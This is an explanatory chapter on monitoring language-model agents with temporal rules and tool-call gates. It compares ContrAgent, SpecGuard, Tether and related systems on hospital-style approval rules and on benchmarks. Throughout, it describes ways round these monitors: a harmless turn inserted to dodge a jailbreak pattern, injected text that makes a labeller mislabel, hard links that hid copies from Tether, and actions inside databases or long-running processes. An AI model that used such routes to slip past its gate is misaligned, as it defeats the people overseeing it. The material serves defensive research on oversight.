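Choosing the intervals is harder in a real system. In *Synthesizing Behavioural Models of Cyber-Physical Systems*, Ayoughi, Jodat and colleagues (2026) use decision trees to find intervals that separate a system's states. They applied the method to a commercial intrusion detector for network routers and to an aircraft autopilot. The detector has five states, from "safe" to "alert", and in a simplified example the method divided the number of network flows at 454 and 3,500. Compared with intervals chosen by experts, the learned ones gave automata with 49% fewer states and transitions and 42% higher accuracy on average. The researchers chose passive learning because steering such systems into a particular state is slow and sometimes nobody knows how. The method stops generating runs once they reveal no new states,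 so it may never observe some of the system's transitions between states.

Intervals cannot express a comparison between two events, such as whether an approval names the same record as the last read. A register automaton can, because it stores a value from one event and compares it with values in later events. Hong, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Synthesis and Verification of Register Automata over Data Sequences*, learn register automata as surrogates for networks that classify sequences of numbers, and check whether a small change to a sequence changes the surrogate's classification. Their surrogates had two to six states and one or two registers. In the 180 runs that reached a conclusion, they discarded 1,837 altered sequences because the alteration changed the surrogate's classification but not the network's. An alteration can also change the network's classification but not the surrogate's,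 so a surrogate that passes this check doesn't prove that the network is stable.

Under Hong and colleagues' settings, a surrogate passes if it disagrees with the network on at most 30 of 600 random samples. This is evidence that the two agree on at least 90% of the sampled distribution, which may be enough to explain a classifier but is too loose for an audit. A surrogate that never breaks Rule B could pass even if the policy breaks it on 4% of traces, so an auditor should check the policy's own response against the rule each time the two disagree.

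## Monitoring language-model agents against temporal rules

Monitoring a language-model agent is simpler than learning a model of it with L*, because a monitor needs only the events. Each tool call the agent makes, such as opening a record or sending an email, can be an event. L* is poorly suited to these agents because their input can be any text and they may respond differently to the same trace the second time.

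### Rule B as a gate on tool calls

To enforce Rule B, the hospital can place the monitor between the agent and its tools, as a gate:

1. The agent proposes a tool call, and the gate holds it.
2. The labelling function turns the call into r, s, a or o.
3. The gate looks up the next state in Rule B's automaton.
4. If that state is *violated*, the gate blocks the call, keeps the old state and returns a message that an approval must come first.
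5. Otherwise, the gate releases the call and saves the new state.

Step 4 departs from the original automaton. On r s a s, that automaton would enter *violated* at the first send and never leave, so the gate would block every later call, including the approved message. Resetting it to *clear* after each block would be worse, because the agent could then get the blocked message through by repeating it. *One Monitor Does Not Fit All* (Ferrando, 2026) recommends a gate that only decides whether the current call may proceed. A separate audit monitor can keep the permanent record of attempted violations.

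The gate also needs a rule for when an event counts. In Ferrando's example, an approval counts only after the approval tool has finished, while a risky action counts as soon as the agent proposes it. For Rule B, a read should count when the gate releases it, and an approval when the approval service confirms it.

Ferrando proves that such a gate prevents every violation under four conditions. First, every effect must pass through the gate. Second, the gate must check calls one at a time against what has actually happened. Third, it must reject every call that would break the rule. Fourth, it must block rejected calls and any call on which the monitor fails, so it cannot open when the monitor times out.

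The first condition is hard to meet if the agent can run its own code. A call to a tool named `run_script` looks like an irrelevant event, but the script may open a record and send it. In *Tether*, Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues (2026) therefore run each command in a disposable copy of the file system. Their program traces the command's requests to the operating system, holds its network traffic and infers actions such as "copy" and "upload". It makes the changes permanent only if the policy allows every inferred action.

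Tether also attaches a label to each file. If the agent copies a confidential record into `report.txt`, that file receives the record's label, and Tether blocks a later upload of it, even though it allowed the same upload command before the copy. Tether cannot track data inside a program, so it treats a script that reads one file and then writes another as having copied the first into the second.

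When several agents work together, none of them knows everything that has happened. Suppose an approver agent approves a message and then revokes the approval, but the revocation is still in transit when the sending agent acts. *Causal Past Logic for Runtime Verification of Distributed LLM Agent Workflows* (Bollig, 2026) evaluates a rule only on the events that the deciding agent could know about, so the message may go out. A monitor that reads a central log in order of sending would block it. An auditor has to decide whether to check if the agent acted correctly on its information or if the hospital broke the rule.

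### How the systems express and check rules

*Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026) presents ContrAgent, which checks tool calls against pairs of LTLf formulas. One formula states what the agent must do, and the other states what it may assume about its environment. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *SpecGuard*, monitor conversations, rather than tool calls, for jailbreaks that span several turns. A jailbreak is an attempt to talk a model into giving harmful help. Each event is a user message and its reply, and the monitor can hold the reply back until it has checked it.

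| System | Specification language | Monitor | What its developers proved |
|---|---|---|---|
| ContrAgent | LTLf contracts | Formulas rewritten after each call, with counters kept separately | For safety rules whose assumptions hold, exact verdicts during the run agree with the verdict at its end |
| SpecGuard | Ten LTLf patterns over 15 statements about a conversation | Automata with two or three states | Each automaton accepts exactly the traces that match its pattern |
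| AgenticRV, Ferrando's framework | Any language, through a common interface | Any monitor that fits the interface | The four conditions for prevention are sufficient |
| Causal Past Logic | Past-time logic that can refer to another agent's latest known event | Truth values and event counters that travel with each message | Each agent computes the correct truth value from what it can know |
| Tether | Allow and deny rules over labelled files and hosts | A label for each resource and for the agent's working memory | Seven properties of the policy, for traces of any length |

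Lean, a proof assistant like Isabelle, checked the last two proofs. Sistla and colleagues let a language model search for their proofs, which is harmless because Lean checks every step. One of the seven properties is that data labelled "secret" never reaches an outside host. This holds for the actions that Tether infers, but no proof covers the inference itself, which the developers tested with random workflows. Bollig's proof covers the algorithm but not the Python program that runs it.

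AgentSpec, an earlier rule language for agents, instead builds each rule from a triggering event, conditions on the current context and an action to take, according to Xiao and colleagues. For Rule B, the trigger would be a proposed message, and the condition would check a stored record of whether a read still awaits approval. Some code has to keep that record up to date, and writing that code amounts to writing Rule B's automaton by hand. The programmer can make mistakes in doing so, as in the example of the forgotten `approved` flag.

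ContrAgent uses progression without a full satisfiability check, so it may detect a permanent violation later than it could. A short delay does little harm in an audit of old logs, but a gate that detects a violation one call late has already released the call that caused it. Rule B avoids this delay because its remaining formula becomes "false" at the offending message.

### What the evaluations measured

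| System and test | Material | Violations caught | False alarms | Added time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ContrAgent, SOPBench | 280 customer-service tasks | 98% of forbidden tasks blocked correctly | Completed 90% of permitted tasks, against 91% without a gate | 0.135 s per task |
| ContrAgent, AgentDojo | Recorded attacks on 22 models | Successful attacks fell from 18.0% to 5.3% | 0.8% | 0.16 ms per call |
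| ContrAgent, R-Judge | 571 recorded runs | 87% | About 3% | |
| SpecGuard, SafeDialBench in Chinese | 3,602 conversations | 98.4% | 2.8% | |
| SpecGuard, SafeDialBench in English | 3,639 conversations | 96.9% | 10.7% | 13.8 ms per turn |
| SpecGuard, SafeMTData | 2,834 conversations | 90.7% | 3.6% | |
| AgenticRV, two monitors together | 34 scripted tool calls | 6 of 6 | 0 of 28 | 0.28 ms for the first monitor, excluding its own computation |
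| Causal Past Logic | Timing tests only | | | 0.05 to 0.07 ms per event |
| Tether, MonitoringBenchHonest | 417 recorded runs | 199 of 199 | 2.3% | Tracing slowed the tests |
| Tether, LinuxArena | 1,517 recorded runs | 145 of 145 | 5.0% | Tracing slowed the tests |

Tether caught all 344 attacks, which is the most striking result and the one that needs the most qualification. If the attacks had been fresh, this would support a miss rate below 0.9% at 95% confidence, but Sistla and colleagues had already refined the policy on traces from the benchmarks. They also counted only runs in which Tether can trace and model every action. Of the other runs they could replay, 28.2% in one benchmark and 22.1% in the other require a judgement about content that no such monitor can make.

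They also tested Auto Mode, a feature of the coding agent Claude Code in which a language model reviews each command, on the same attacks. Given Tether's policy, Auto Mode caught 89.2% of them. Its false-alarm rate was much higher than Tether's on MonitoringBenchHonest, at 14.7%, but lower on LinuxArena, at 1.7%.

Even a 5% false alarm rate is a burden when attacks are rare. If one run in 1,000 is an attack and the monitor catches it, the other 999 runs produce about 50 false alarms. An operator who sees 50 harmless alerts for each real one may stop reading the alerts.

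ContrAgent's 98% on SOPBench comes from live runs. On recorded runs from the same benchmark, the same rules caught only about 75% of 5,435 unsafe traces. They caught 55% of the 95 unsafe traces from Gemini 2.5 Flash, the model used in the live test. The live test measures whether forbidden tasks end safely, while the recorded test measures whether the monitor recognises each unsafe trace. Xiao and colleagues attribute the missed traces to missing rules, so the recorded-run results are the better guide to how much of a policy the rules cover.

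In the AgentDojo test, Xiao and colleagues took the list of legitimate recipients partly from the benchmark's own solutions to each task, which gave the monitor an advantage it would not have in a hospital. A variant with rules learned from the recorded attacks reduced successful attacks to 1.7%, but they tested it on those same attacks.

A count of violations can also depend on one minor rule. In another benchmark, τ²-bench, Claude 3.7 broke a rule against writing to the user and calling a tool in the same turn in 97–99% of its successful runs. When that rule was counted, the share of tasks the model completed without a violation on all four attempts was 0% in all three domains. Without that rule, the share was between 19% and 59%, depending on the domain. An auditor should therefore report violations for each rule separately.

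Li and colleagues compared SpecGuard with four language models trained to recognise harmful content. They scored each by F1, which combines the share of violations caught with the share of alarms that are correct and has a maximum of 1.

| Test | Best of the four models | SpecGuard, rules within one turn | SpecGuard, all rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafeDialBench, Chinese | 0.759 | 0.975 | 0.981 |
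| SafeDialBench, English | 0.652 | 0.899 | 0.942 |
| SafeMTData | 0.717 | 0.877 | 0.939 |

Most of the lead doesn't depend on rules that span two turns, so it comes mainly from the labels. Those rules still help, catching another 184 attacks on SafeMTData while adding five false alarms.

SpecGuard's "next turn" operator has the same weakness as "exactly k steps" in Rule A. One pattern matches a harmful aim in one turn followed by a request to continue in the next, so an attacker could evade it by putting a harmless question in between. Li and colleagues compensate with labels that summarise the earlier conversation, such as "an earlier turn established the aim". This puts part of the monitor's memory in the labelling function, where an auditor who reads only the three-state automata will miss it.

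### Rules that need more than a finite automaton

Many rules for agents involve a count, a comparison of data or a rate over time. Some of these rules are regular but need a huge automaton, and others are not regular. A bound can make a rule regular, and a stored value can replace many states.

| Rule | What makes it finite | States | Alternative with stored values |
|---|---|---|---|
| No more messages than approvals | Unused approvals count only up to ten | 12 | One counter |
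| An approval must name the record last read | There are a million record numbers | 1,000,002 | Three states and one record number |
| Every record read needs its own approval | There are 20 records | 1,048,577 | A list of records awaiting approval |
| At most five messages in any 60 consecutive events | Nothing needed | Up to 5,495,793 | The positions of the last five messages |
| At most five messages in any 60 seconds | The count restarts every minute | 7 | The times of the last five messages |

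Each bound can change the rule that the monitor enforces. If the monitor caps unused approvals at ten, it doesn't count an eleventh. If it enforces a limit of five messages per minute with a count that restarts every minute, an agent can send ten messages within a few seconds, five just before noon and five just after. The monitor can avoid this by storing the times of the last five messages and checking, when a sixth arrives, whether the oldest of them is less than 60 seconds old.

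ContrAgent keeps such counters outside the automaton. The labelling function compares the count with the limit and passes only the result to the automaton. This gives correct verdicts at run time, but the auditor can no longer do some of the exact checks. Two monitors with identical automata may give different verdicts because their counters work differently. In the automaton, "at most 5 calls" and "more than 7 calls" are also unrelated propositions that could both be true. Xiao and colleagues have to add arithmetic facts, such as that these two exclude each other, before they can check a set of rules for conflicts.

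Ferrando tested a rule that compares data. It allows an agent to send a report about an incident only after an approval for the same incident. In a scripted test with eight requests to send a report, six of them unsafe, a monitor that kept a separate state for each incident made no mistakes. When Ferrando removed the incident numbers, an approval for incident A allowed a report about incident B. Rule B has the same gap if the hospital's approvals do not name a record.

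Tether and Causal Past Logic also need more than a finite automaton. An agent can create any number of files, and Tether stores a label for each. Bollig's monitors for Causal Past Logic count events without limit so that an agent can tell which of two reports about another agent is newer. This adds 1.2 kilobytes to each message in an example with four agents. In a scaling test with another formula, the extra data grew from 1.1 kilobytes with two agents to 17 kilobytes with 32 agents.

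### When a language model supplies the labels

Tool names show that the agent opened a record or sent a message, but not whether the record was confidential. If Rule B applies only to confidential records, something has to read each record and classify it, and a language model is the obvious candidate. The automaton would then apply the rule exactly, but to labels that may be wrong.

Suppose the model labels each record correctly with probability 0.98, and its errors are independent. The probability that it labels 20 records correctly is

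$$0.98^{20}\approx 0.67.$$

For a 99% chance that all 20 are right, each label would have to be right with probability 0.9995.

The effect on the verdict depends on what the model has to decide. For example, the agent might open 20 records and then send a message without approval.

| What the language model decides | True situation | Wrong verdict | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether each record is confidential | None is | False alarm | 33% |
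| Whether each record is confidential | Exactly one is | Missed violation | 1.4% |
| Whether each of 20 chat messages after a confidential read is an approval | None is | Missed violation | 33% |

A single false "confidential" label among 20 records raises an alarm. To miss the violation in the second row, the model has to mislabel the confidential record and also label the other 19 correctly. In the third row, one false approval lets the message through. A language model can therefore help decide what the rule restricts, with some false alarms, but it should not decide what counts as permission, and approvals should come from a system that issues them.

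Labelling errors are also unlikely to be independent. A model that misreads one discharge letter will probably misread others written from the same template. The probability that all 20 labels are right could then be higher than 67%, but the errors would come in clusters. An attacker can also insert text into a document that causes the model to label the document harmless.

Most of the systems above avoid the problem by using fixed programs for their labels, and none of these evaluations isolates a language model's error on single labels. The available measurements are less direct:

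- In ContrAgent, most labels are facts such as "the agent called this tool". When Xiao and colleagues corrected the most influential label in the recorded SOPBench runs, detection rose only from 75.1% to 75.4%.
- SpecGuard's labels come from 52 fixed text matchers and six that relate their findings. With the same automata, false alarms were 2.8% in Chinese and 10.7% in English, so the difference comes from the labels or the conversations.
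- Of Tether's 74 false alarms, 17 came from commands such as a search through all files, which opened secret files without necessarily using their contents.
- Auto Mode, where a language model gives the whole verdict, missed 10.8% of the attacks even with the written policy. It could also give different verdicts on the same run.

In one of Ferrando's tests, a report contained a secret, but the temporal monitor received the label "not secret" and let the report through. A second monitor, which searched the text for a fixed string, blocked it. The search worked because Ferrando had chosen the string in advance, so the test shows that an independent check can catch a labelling error, but not how well one would work on real secrets.

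For a deployed model, auditors should use the hand-labelled sample to estimate the labelling function's error rates separately for each letter and each direction of error. A single accuracy figure would hide the difference between the first and third rows of the table above.

### Arguments for and against temporal monitors

With fixed labels, a temporal monitor always gives the same verdict on the same trace, whichever model runs the agent. Xiao and colleagues repeated their SOPBench test with a weaker model. An agent that had the rules only in its prompt prevented 94% of forbidden outcomes with the stronger model and 45% with the weaker one. With the gate, it prevented 98% with both models. The weaker agent completed fewer permitted tasks, because a gate can stop an agent's actions but doesn't improve its ability to do the tasks.

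Inspectable rules also make faults easier to repair. Sistla and colleagues told an agent to get past Tether, and the agent's success rate fell from 40% to 0% over three versions of Tether. Early on, Tether's tracing missed hard links, which give a file a second name. Once a programmer fixes a gap like this, it stays fixed for every agent, whereas a new instruction to a language-model reviewer may still fail on a similar case.

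Critics can object that someone has to foresee each rule. The traces that ContrAgent missed on SOPBench support this objection. So do the AgentDojo attacks that got past it, 82% of which involved no malicious tool call. Broad rules partly answer the objection. A rule such as "secret data never leaves" covers routes that nobody has listed, if the monitor can recognise the data. But an agent that is allowed to edit a program can add a harmful line without breaking any rule about files and hosts.

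Such cases need a content monitor as well as a temporal one. In Ferrando's scripted test, each monitor alone missed two of six unsafe calls, but together they blocked all six because they missed different calls. This is the reason for using both, though the test is far too small to estimate miss rates.

The other main objection is that a monitor misses whatever happens outside its view. Tether reduces this gap by tracing whole commands, but it cannot yet follow what happens inside a database or in a process that keeps running after the command ends. Sistla and colleagues' approach can block both entirely, which closes the gap but also stops agents whose work needs a database.

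Current AI policy uses "monitorability" in a broader sense that includes this problem. In that sense, the word usually means that people can observe and understand a system well enough to notice misbehaviour, for example by reading a model's written reasoning. The formal property depends only on the rule, so Rule B is formally monitorable even if the hospital logs nothing.
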